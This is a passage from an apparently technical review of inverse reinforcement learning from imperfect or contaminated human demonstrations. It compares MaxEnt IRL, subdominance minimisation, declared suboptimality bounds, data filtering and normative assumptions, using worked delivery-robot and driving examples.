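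However, the researchers set every inverse temperature to 1 and every suboptimality bound to 0.1. This is reasonable when all the demonstrators are about equally good. In the improving case, it prevented the MaxEnt baseline from giving better demonstrators more influence, which a method that estimates temperatures might have done. The new method also lacked information about which demonstrators were better, but it had a baseline policy for comparison. The error measure is also lenient towards rewards that barely distinguish good behaviour from bad.

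The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The win rate was how often the learned model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Averaged over different numbers of demonstrators, it was 0.702 for the new method and 0.323 for MaxEnt, which is worse than guessing. The new method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five.

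The choice of baseline may explain much of this difference. The baseline answer had "unknown" in place of every tool name, the same mistake the demonstrators made. With five demonstrators, one fifth of the tool names at any step are correct and four fifths are "unknown". Subtracting the baseline leaves a positive term for the correct tool and a negative one for "unknown". MaxEnt had no baseline and learned to favour the most common answer. A fairer test would give the baseline to both methods or to neither.

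### When a declared bound is too small

None of these experiments included a demonstrator far worse than the bound allowed. Suppose a third warehouse operator takes route A but stops for a 20-minute phone call, so the run takes 22 minutes and uses 2 watt-hours. If a minute is really worth 2 watt-hours, the weight on time is 2/3. The weighted total is then 15.3 for this run and 1.8 for route B, so the run's true suboptimality is 13.5. The table shows what remains after the learner combines this run with the other two operators' constraints.

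| Declared bound for the idle run | Remaining values of a minute (Wh) | True value of 2 included? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 to 2.33 | Yes |
| 14 | 1 to 2.21 | Yes |
| 11 | 1 to 1.22 | No |
| 8 | None | No |

With a generous bound, the idle run does no harm, and a bound of 14 even narrows the range slightly. A bound of 11 excludes the true weight, every remaining weight leads the planner to choose route A, and the user gets no warning. A bound of 8 leaves no weights, so the user can tell that something is wrong. Adding good runs can't fix either result, because a new constraint never brings back a reward that an earlier one excluded. In MaxEnt IRL, by contrast, 60 good runs were enough to outweigh one idle run.

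If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting with loose values and tightening them while checking performance. Using one bound for everyone would work badly here, because it must be at least 13.5 to keep the true weights, and at that level the runs on routes A and B rule out nothing. If the bound is tightened until only one pair of weights remains, it reaches 1.33, and a minute is worth just 0.07 watt-hours under that pair.

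The idle run can also affect the final choice when its bound is correct, because the selection rule uses the demonstrators' average performance. Suppose a randomly driven robot, the baseline, takes 30 minutes and uses 30 watt-hours. Without the idle run, the demonstrators average 1.5 minutes and 2.75 watt-hours, so they improve on the baseline more in time than in energy. The rule therefore picks the highest allowed weight on time, and the planner chooses route B. With the idle run and a safe bound of 20, the average time rises to 8.3 minutes, and the improvement becomes larger in energy. The rule then picks the lowest allowed weight on time, and the planner chooses route A.

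The supervisor may find it easier to say that a terrible run was at least a certain amount worse than optimal, and Poiani and colleagues note that their theory also covers this case. If she declares the idle run at least 5 worse, the weight on time must be at least 0.25. Any figure up to 13.5 would be safe, so she needs only a rough idea of how bad the run was.

### Softer tests

A yes-or-no test treats a reward that narrowly fails the same as one that fails badly. *Reward Compatibility*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), instead scores each reward by the expert's suboptimality under it, which shows how far the reward is from passing. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, a learner can't estimate the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, even if rewards and dynamics are linear in known features.

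For the language model, Kim and colleagues replaced the strict constraints with penalties on the squared excess over each bound. No single demonstration can then exclude a reward outright, but the method becomes sensitive to outliers again, because a demonstrator who exceeds the bound by ten times as much as another incurs a hundred times the penalty.

Another option is to keep a reward even if it violates a few bounds. Shahmoradi and Lee (2019), in *Quantile Inverse Optimization*, study the related problem of inferring a linear cost from decisions. In one of their examples, a standard method fitted to four decisions puts all the weight on the second of two variables. Adding one outlier shifts all the weight to the first. Their alternative fits the cost to a chosen share of the decisions and ignores the largest errors. For ten deliveries, a similar rule would keep any weights that satisfy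 at least nine of the ten bounds. One bad bound could then not exclude the true weights, provided the other nine were correct.

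## Whether cleaning the data is enough

If deleting a few bad demonstrations fixed MaxEnt IRL's sensitivity to them, engineers would have little need for noise models, rankings, declared bounds or subdominance. The most direct evidence comes from a cursor-pointing experiment in which Ziebart and colleagues compared MaxEnt IRL with subdominance minimisation on human demonstrations, before and after removing the slowest ones.

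### Twenty people and 300 targets

Twenty people without motor impairments each completed 300 pointing tasks. The target was a circle with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, placed at random at least 200 pixels from the starting point. Ziebart and colleagues used 200 of each person's tasks for training and 100 for testing, for a total of 4,000 training movements and 2,000 test movements. The same people appear in both sets, so the test covers new targets but not new people.

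The six cost features are the sums of squared position, velocity and acceleration, each measured along the line from the start to the target and at right angles to it. Each method learned a weight for every feature. A planner then computed the lowest-cost movement for each test target, and the researchers counted how many of the human movements had higher values than the planned movement on all six features.

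Ziebart and colleagues had already cleaned the recordings once before applying either method. They cut out the time before the cursor started moving and after it stopped, and deleted single-step "jitters", where a recorded position was more than five times as far from the previous position as the next one was. In three movements from one task, the recorded cursor position had jumped to the corner of the screen for a single step. A jump of 1,000 pixels and back adds about 2,000,000 to the sum of squared velocities, while a steady 450-pixel movement lasting one second totals about 2,000. Ziebart and colleagues expect such errors to harm MaxEnt IRL significantly but to have no effect on subdominance minimisation, because the errors only make a demonstration easier to beat. The paper's results for "uncleaned" data therefore already include some cleaning, and it gives no scores for the raw recordings.

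### What the two methods learned

MaxEnt IRL fitted weights to all three sideways features to match how much people strayed from the straight line, and put a large weight on acceleration towards the target. Subdominance minimisation hardly used these features. Even a small weight on sideways position keeps the planned movement on the line, where it beats every human, and a movement that beats a person on velocity usually beats them on acceleration too. Subdominance minimisation therefore mainly had to set the trade-off between position and velocity along the line, which determines how fast the cursor moves.

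A simplified example shows why speed matters so much. Suppose someone stops for 0.3 seconds just after starting, then moves steadily to the target in 0.7 seconds. At 100 recordings a second, over a distance D, the position sum is 30D² + 70D²/3 ≈ 53D² and the velocity sum is D²/70. As before, a steady movement lasting T recordings has sums of TD²/3 and D²/T, so it beats this person on both features if it takes between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds. The range is much narrower for a person who wastes no time. The planner therefore needs a speed within as many people's ranges as possible, and a few very slow movements can shift MaxEnt IRL away from that speed.

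On the test tasks, subdominance minimisation beat 78% of the human movements on every feature, and MaxEnt IRL beat 50%.

### Removing the slowest movements

Ziebart and colleagues then removed the slowest training movements for each task, in increasing proportions, and retrained both methods. MaxEnt IRL improved most with the first removals and reached 72% at best. On this task, cleaning therefore recovered up to 22 of the 28 percentage points that had separated the two methods, which supports the claim that a few poor demonstrations cause much of the loss in performance. However, MaxEnt IRL never matched what subdominance minimisation achieved without cleaning.

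Subdominance minimisation gradually got worse as the training movements became less like the test movements. MaxEnt IRL overtook it once the researchers had removed 70% or more of the training movements, leaving at most six of the 20 per task. When they also removed the slowest test movements in the same proportion, subdominance minimisation stayed ahead at every level. The full test set is the fairer comparison for a user who wants to beat everyone, including slow and careful people, while the reduced set is fairer for someone who regards slow movements as mistakes.

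Ziebart and colleagues also measured how much each method depends on which demonstrations it is trained on. They learned separate weights from each of the 100 test tasks and compared the resulting movement with the one planned from the full training set. Learning from a single task raised the movement's cost by an average of 3.68% for MaxEnt IRL and 1.03% for subdominance minimisation. But they scored each method's movements with that method's own cost function, so the two percentages are on different scales. The percentages also measure stability rather than accuracy, since a method that ignored the data and always planned the same movement would score 0%.

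### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers one simple task, and the score is close to what subdominance minimisation is designed to improve, while MaxEnt IRL has a different objective. Suppose a delivery robot takes 1.01 minutes and uses 1 watt-hour, while the demonstration took 1 minute and used 2 watt-hours. With weights of 1 per minute and 0.5 per watt-hour, the robot's weighted total is 1.51 and the demonstration's is 2, where lower is better. The robot still fails the test because it was 0.6 seconds slower.

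Beating people on every feature can also be a poor guide to doing the task well, as the lunar lander with learned features showed. Shah and colleagues report two more such cases. GAIL's hopping robot beat demonstrations on every feature 6.4 times as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did, and a walking robot that copied the demonstrators' actions did so 8.73 times as often. Each was the highest rate for its robot, yet both robots scored below the average demonstration on the true reward. MinSubFI had much lower rates on both robots and much higher true scores. So the critics' method doesn't always score higher on this measure, but a 28-point lead on it may not mean doing better at what the demonstrators cared about. Nobody knows the true cost function of the 20 people with the cursor, and Shah and colleagues didn't test MaxEnt IRL.

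Ziebart and colleagues argue that completion time is at least as good a guide to quality on this task as a learned criterion would be, and that more complex tasks rarely have a guide this good. A filter would probably help less on those tasks. However, completion time doesn't distinguish someone who hesitated from someone who moved slowly and steadily. Hesitation is wasteful, but a slow, steady movement has a low velocity sum and is hard to beat on that feature. A filter that removed only hesitation might have taken MaxEnt IRL above 72%.

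### Removing too little or too much

Even a filter that ranks the runs correctly needs a cut-off. In the delivery robot example, we again assume that competent runs follow the Boltzmann model. Their times average 1 minute and their energy use averages 2 watt-hours, with the two varying independently, so a minute is worth 2 watt-hours. The table shows what MaxEnt IRL would learn from many runs after an engineer deletes the slowest.

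| Slowest runs removed | Value of a minute, all runs competent (Wh) | Value of a minute, 10% delayed by 20 minutes (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 2.37 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 3.35 | 2.76 |

Removing exactly the delayed runs recovers the correct value of a minute. Removing half of them leaves most of the error, and removing twice as many runs as necessary overstates the value by more than a third. Under the Boltzmann model, even a competent operator has some slow runs, so fitting the model without them overestimates how much she valued time. At the overstated value of 2.76, the planner would use 2.5 watt-hours to save a minute, although the operator would not.

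The engineer therefore has to know, at least roughly, how contaminated the data is. In this example, the gap between competent and delayed runs would make the cut-off obvious. The cut-off between ordinary movements and outliers is less clear in the cursor data, where Ziebart and colleagues found that outliers in both time and position were common.

### Harmful demonstrations that look ordinary

A second kind of evidence comes from experiments that add a known share of bad data to good data. *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, reports such experiments in two simulated grid-worlds. Each dataset contained 1,000 trajectories. Some came from a competent but slightly random expert, and the rest were either random or deliberately misleading. Alipanah used MaxEnt IRL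 to learn a reward from the mixture, trained a new policy to maximise that reward, and scored the policy on the true reward.

In CliffWorld, an agent has ten steps to reach a goal worth 10 points. It loses 10 points if it steps off a cliff and 1 point for each step. Over 30 runs, 10% misleading data did about as much harm as 50% random data. In Four Rooms, the agent has 50 steps to get through narrow passages, and the worst square carries a penalty of only 3 points. Over 24 runs, the misleading data still did more harm than the random data, but the difference was smaller and the policy got worse more gradually. Alipanah attributes this to the milder penalties, the larger number of states and the longer trajectories, in which a few bad steps matter less.

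The thesis also derives a simple formula for the harm from the feature-matching guarantee. Let c be the contamination, and let V_good and V_bad be the average true rewards of the good and bad trajectories. Then

V_learned = (1 − c) V_good + c V_bad

so the loss is c × (V_good − V_bad). By this formula, if 10% misleading data does as much harm as 50% random data, the misleading trajectories must fall short of the expert by about five times as much on average. Like the guarantee, the formula needn't hold exactly for policies that maximise the learned reward, as Alipanah's did, though she describes the decline as often linear.

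The formula also implies that bad trajectories can do little harm, even in large numbers, if their average features are almost the same as the expert's. This is because V_good − V_bad is at most the length of the true weight vector times the distance between the two groups' average features. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) reports the same pattern in experiments.

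But a group of demonstrations can have an unusual average even if no single run is unusual. Suppose one operator supplies 30% of the delivery runs and always dawdles, taking 2.5 minutes and using 2 watt-hours. About 8% of competent runs take at least that long, so none of his runs stands out. Together, his runs raise the average time to 1.45 minutes, lower the value of a minute to 1.38 watt-hours and make the planner choose route A. Deleting every run longer than 3 minutes removes about 5% of the competent runs and none of his, so the value of a minute rises only to 1.47 watt-hours and the planner still chooses route A. Filtering out unusual runs would therefore miss this operator, although it would remove a run delayed by a phone call. Comparing operators' averages would reveal the problem, provided the recordings show who made each run.

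Alipanah also tried to detect the misleading trajectories without labels. She trained a neural network to compress each trajectory into a short list of numbers and plotted the results. In Four Rooms, the expert and misleading trajectories separated clearly. In CliffWorld they overlapped, and the expert's own trajectories split into several clusters. Detection was therefore harder in the grid-world where the harm was greater. The thesis reports no detection rates and doesn't retrain the learner on filtered data, so it doesn't establish how much of the harm filtering would have prevented.

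The misleading data is a poor model of ordinary carelessness because honest demonstrators don't coordinate their mistakes. The random data is a closer model, and at 10% it did far less harm. Many honest mistakes, such as those caused by phone calls, fall between the two because they skew the data in one direction.

### Cleaning in robot learning

Researchers who train robots have tested data cleaning more widely. Their results show whether removing human demonstrations reliably helps, but not how it affects learned trade-offs, because most of these researchers use behaviour cloning, which copies actions without inferring a cost function.

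In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used quality-labelled human demonstrations from the RoboMimic benchmark and recordings of their own. Removing demonstrations helped in a difficult two-armed task and in tying a knot. In a third task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse, and in a fourth, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. The highest-rated demonstrations didn't always produce the best-performing robot. One of their selection methods did better than selecting by quality label in three of five comparisons.

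A filter can also discard the better strategy. In another of their tasks, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrators slid the bin, and the others lifted it into position first. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, and the original robot failed every time. Filters based on quality rated the lifting demonstrations as worse because they varied more, and the robots trained on the filtered data went on sliding. Agia and colleagues achieved a success rate between 84% and 88% with a method that runs the trained robot, records its successes and failures, and estimates which demonstrations led to them, but someone must judge the outcome of each run. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also improves robots by removing poor demonstrations, but the user has to supply a small set of examples of the desired behaviour.

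Correcting a demonstration may be better than deleting it. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) deals with recordings with the wrong written instructions. On one set of real robot tasks, deleting the recordings flagged as wrong raised the average success rate from 73.8% to 78.8%, while relabelling them raised it to 90.0%. Deletion also removed examples of the precise movements the robot needed to place objects. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) likewise keeps the useful segments of a poor demonstration. For the delivery robot, this would mean cutting out the phone call and keeping the minute of good driving around it, much as Ziebart and colleagues cut the waiting time out of their cursor recordings.

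### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would give people a known cost function and pay them according to it, for example by deducting a fixed amount for each second and each unit of energy. The researchers could then score every method by the true cost of its behaviour on new tasks and by how closely its learned trade-offs match the ones they set. Neither score would favour either side. The experiment should cover several tasks, including some where the slowest demonstrations aren't the worst, and the test should include people who contributed no training data.

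The researchers would add known shares of poor demonstrations, from 1% to perhaps 30%. These should include single long delays, consistent dawdling, and runs that are very poor on one feature but exceptionally good on another. The last kind also misleads subdominance minimisation. The researchers would then compare subdominance minimisation on all the data with three versions of MaxEnt IRL: one trained on all the data, one trained after a filter that has no quality labels and sets its own cut-off, and one trained after removing exactly the demonstrations known to be poor.

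If MaxEnt IRL still performed worse in the comparison after the exact removal of poor demonstrations, cleaning would not be enough, however good the filter. If it caught up after the exact removal but not after the unlabelled filter, the remaining problem would be finding the poor demonstrations. If it caught up after the unlabelled filter too, most users could keep MaxEnt IRL and clean their data.

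## Whether quality can be recognised without being told

In the delivery robot example, deleting exactly the delayed runs restored the right trade-off, but this requires knowing which runs were delayed. A learner can only classify the 21-minute run as a mistake by assuming that the operator wanted to finish sooner, because the run was a success if she wanted the robot to stand still. Recognising quality therefore means separating what people want from how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can do this from behaviour alone.

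### Goals and errors in the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, habits and errors. Her policy, which is what she does in every situation, is π = p(R). They assume that the learner is given π exactly and only has to infer which planner and reward produced it.

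Suppose the operator drives the robot straight to its destination but stops whenever her phone rings. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted | Quick deliveries | Well, except when the phone rings |
| Backwards | Slow deliveries | As the distracted operator would if she wanted quick ones |
| Aimless | Nothing | By a fixed routine |
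| Contented | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |

All four predict the same behaviour on every future delivery, so further recordings can't show which is right. But they imply different judgements of the 20-minute wait, which is a mistake if she is distracted, a success if she is contented, and the only part of the run that served her aim if she has everything backwards.

Every reward R fits the policy π, because a planner p that ignores R and always returns π gives p(R) = π.

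Inverse reinforcement learning is more ambiguous when the planner is unknown as well as the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when the noise model, the dynamics and the discount factor are all fixed, the rewards that fit differ only by additions that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. With an unknown planner, two rewards that fit equally well can rank all policies in opposite orders. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the learner does, its loss under at least one of the possible rewards is at least half the greatest loss that any policy could suffer.

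### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Preferring the simplest explanation may not lead to the conclusion that the operator was distracted. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and they find that this measure favours the wrong explanations.

1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy. So a program for any explanation that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
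2. The aimless and contented explanations consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.
3. The distracted explanation must also specify what she wants, which calls distract her and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human error is therefore longer, though they offer this as a conjecture.
4. The backwards explanation takes the distracted one and adds two minus signs. The two have almost the same length, so simplicity can't tell a goal from its opposite.

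The argument depends on a programming language in which steps such as adding a minus sign are short. Someone could invent a language that expresses the distracted explanation in a single symbol, but choosing that language would mean deciding the answer in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann find that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

Seeing how a person makes decisions might reveal what they want. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and bets against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may be judging her chances by her cards, in which case she expects to win and wants the money, or by Bob's confidence, in which case she expects to lose and wants to flatter him. Reading her decision procedure would reveal which is true, provided that the reader understood what each part of it meant, but no learner has that kind of access to a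 robot operator.

People recognise each other's mistakes and often agree on what counts as one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, called normative assumptions. MaxEnt IRL makes such an assumption when it fixes the planner to the Boltzmann model, and it couldn't produce an answer without one.

The assumption can be slightly wrong, because the bound Hong and colleagues proved tolerates small errors in the model. But the bound helps only after someone has chosen a roughly correct planner.

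Ziebart and colleagues cite the impossibility result as a reason not to model human error. Subdominance minimisation needs no such model, but someone must first declare that less of each feature is better. This is also a normative assumption, and it immediately rules out the backwards operator.

### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner has to assume. They trained a neural network as the planner so that it could learn whatever systematic errors the demonstrators made. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, then added one of two further assumptions. One version gave the learner the true reward for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. The other gave it no rewards but assumed that demonstrators are close to optimal, so the researchers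 first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent.

The simulations used 12 kinds of demonstrator on small grids. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of the 12 also chose their actions with Boltzmann noise. The middle column below gives the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner obtained when it used the inferred reward, averaged over all 12. The last column shows how often the learner correctly predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

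| Planner | Maximum reward obtained | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned, with neither | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. Without either further assumption, the learner predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted. The paper lists exactly 2.6% for each of the 12 demonstrators, which suggests either a solution unrelated to the data or an error in the table. The conclusion doesn't depend on that figure, since a variant that trained the planner and the reward in turn scored −3.9%.

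Shah and colleagues were also cautious about the successful versions, because a neural network plans imperfectly. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward and the learned planners about 87%. The researchers wrote that this loss dwarfed the benefit of learning the biases, but their averages are more favourable to learning. The exact planner averaged 71.9% over all 12 demonstrators, and scored only 8.7% when the demonstrator chose with Boltzmann noise but was otherwise optimal. It therefore did better than the learned planners when its assumption about the demonstrator was correct, but could do far worse when that assumption was wrong.

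The experiment used simulated demonstrators with consistent faults. The warehouse operator, however, plans normally on nine runs and takes a phone call on the tenth, which violates the assumption that a person always plans the same way.

Errors can be useful when their type is known. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person near a hole moves away from it whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer where that reward is. A filter that deleted risky behaviour would discard this evidence.

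### What each remedy must be given

Each remedy makes its own normative assumption. For each assumption, the table gives one case in which it fails. In every case, the true value of a minute is 2 watt-hours, and the planner should choose route B if it learns any value above 1.5.

| What the user must supply | Remedies that rely on it | A case in which it fails | Learned value of a minute (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
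| A sound majority | Filters for unusual runs, sparse-noise models | Most operators leave the brake partly on | Rises to 5 |
| Demonstrators' identities | IRLEED, mixtures of good and poor policies | All operators share a bad habit | Falls to 0.67 |
| Scores or rankings | 2IWIL, T-REX, learned confidence weights | The supervisor looks only at the clock | Rises above 6 |
| Noise makes behaviour worse | D-REX, SSRR | The operator always drives too slowly | Falls below 0.5 |
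| Features of which less is better | Subdominance minimisation | A delay protects someone | Stays at 2.36 |
| Bounds on suboptimality | Feasible reward sets | The supervisor overrates an operator | Falls to 1.5 or less |

Keeping only the most common kind of run can make the result worse when most runs are poor. For example, if six of ten operators leave the brake partly on and use 5 watt-hours in 1 minute, while the other four use 2, MaxEnt IRL trained on all ten runs values a minute at 3.8 watt-hours. The filter deletes the four good runs and raises the value to 5, so it does more harm than leaving the data alone. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) criticises two existing methods, BED and BCND, for assuming that most demonstrations are good, which may be false for data from non-expert users.

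**Identities.** Every operator waits two minutes for a signal that no longer works, so each run takes 3 minutes and uses 2 watt-hours. IRLEED models how people differ from one another, but these operators all behave alike, so it learns the same 0.67 as MaxEnt IRL. The method of Pan and colleagues also needs the share of good actions to vary between people. Even then, it relies on an expert checking at least one action, which gives it information that no amount of unlabelled behaviour could.

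**Scores or rankings.** A supervisor with a stopwatch ranks a run of 0.5 minutes and 5 watt-hours above one of 1 minute and 2 watt-hours. The true value of a minute is 2 watt-hours, so time and energy together come to 6 watt-hours for the faster run and 4 for the slower one. Weights agree with her ranking only if they make a minute worth more than 6 watt-hours.

Sometimes no correct ranking exists. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives the example of demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks. *LOPAL* (2026) points out that a single score can also hide differences within a demonstration.

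If an operator always uses the lowest speed setting, a run takes 4 minutes and uses 1 watt-hour. Adding noise by choosing settings at random changes this to 2 minutes and 2 watt-hours, which lowers the true cost from 9 to 6. D-REX still ranks the original run higher. Under any weights consistent with that ranking, a minute is worth less than 0.5 watt-hours.

Subdominance minimisation assumes that less time and energy is better. An operator stops the robot for 20 minutes while paramedics treat someone in the aisle. The learner records only time and energy, so it cannot distinguish this run from the one with the phone call. Because the method is resistant to outliers, it still values a minute at 2.36 watt-hours, and the robot fails to learn anything about waiting for people.

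Suppose a supervisor declares that an operator who takes route A is optimal. She is nearly right, because when the weights add up to 1, route A's true weighted total of time and energy is only 0.17 higher than route B's. But her declaration sets the bound on the operator's suboptimality at zero, which excludes every value of a minute above 1.5 watt-hours, including the true one.

The assumption that less of each feature is better seems the safest when the list of features is short and complete, because an engineer can examine the list before anyone records a demonstration. For example, she can ask whether anyone would ever want a delivery to take longer, and the answer may reveal a missing feature. But checking whether most runs are good, or whether noise makes them worse, requires information about quality that the learner doesn't have.

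For tasks with open-ended costs, a few comparisons from several people are probably safer than trusting the majority. These people can at least discuss disputed cases and change their minds. Stating a numerical bound is harder, since they need some idea of the cost weights to say how much worse a run is, though contradictory bounds can reveal a problem.

### A slow driver who is careful

The hardest case for all these methods is a driver who is slow for a good reason. Suppose a learner records ten car trips along the same road. Seven drivers each take 10 minutes and pass cyclists too closely four times. The other three each take 20 minutes and make one close pass. Under the same simple model as in the warehouse, the value of avoiding a close pass, in minutes, is the average trip time divided by the average number of close passes.

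| How the learner treats the careful trips | Value of avoiding one close pass (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Like any others | 4.2 |
| Deletes them for being slow | 2.5 |
| Gives them their own inverse temperature | 4.4 |
| Ranks them below the hurried trips | Less than 3.3 |
| Ranks them above the hurried trips | More than 3.3 |

If a new street takes four minutes longer but avoids one close pass, a planner trained on all ten trips chooses it, while one trained on trips filtered by completion time doesn't. The figure of 4.2 isn't correct either, because it averages two groups with different priorities. But filtering resolves the disagreement in favour of the hurried drivers, although nobody decided that they were right. Ranking the trips also resolves it, but the result depends on whether the person ranking them drives or cycles to work.

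A separate inverse temperature does no harm here. The careful drivers' extra minutes and fewer close passes roughly balance under the learned weights, so the model doesn't classify them as careless. Their trips also influence subdominance minimisation, since they are hard to beat on close passes.

Both protections disappear if nobody records close passes. In the data, the careful trips then look like those of an incompetent driver, taking twice as long over the same distance. A 9-minute trip scores better on every recorded feature, however close the car comes to cyclists.

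Automatic measures of quality also involve this choice. *SynIL* (2026) describes two recent filters, one based on how smooth a trajectory is and the other on predicted progress on the task. A slow, steady driver would probably score well on smoothness and badly on progress. A driver who brakes hard for a child would score badly on smoothness. Asking the drivers why they slowed down would be more informative than either measure.

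### A shared test

A fair comparison would apply all the remedies to one set of human demonstrations whose quality people had judged independently. Nobody appears to have published one as of October 2026. Ziebart and colleagues observed in 2022 that researchers had tested methods for demonstrations of varying quality almost exclusively on computer-generated data. Such data often fits the method's assumption, as it did for IRLEED. The quality-labelled RoboMimic demonstrations that Agia and colleagues used come closest, but their experiments didn't test whether a learner recovers the right trade-offs.

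The recordings should include the demonstrators' identities and a common list of cost features. The judges should rate short sections as well as whole demonstrations, without knowing any algorithm's ratings. The demonstrators should explain their slow stretches so the judges can distinguish caution from hesitation. Some versions of the dataset should have a majority of poor demonstrations, and others a minority of careful ones.

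Each remedy would receive only the information it needs, and the researchers would report how much work it took to supply. They would compare the remedy's ratings with the judges' and test the learned behaviour on new tasks. If a remedy used no quality labels and still agreed with the judges on both the poor majority and the careful minority, that would show that its assumption works for ordinary human data. If remedies succeeded only with rankings, the test would show how many rankings they needed.

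The judges will sometimes disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgements about what is rational differed between cultures and between people in one culture, and even changed when the same person heard a counterargument. The dataset should therefore include every judge's ratings instead of an average. Otherwise, if seven judges in ten disliked slow driving, a method could earn a high score by treating every careful driver as incompetent.
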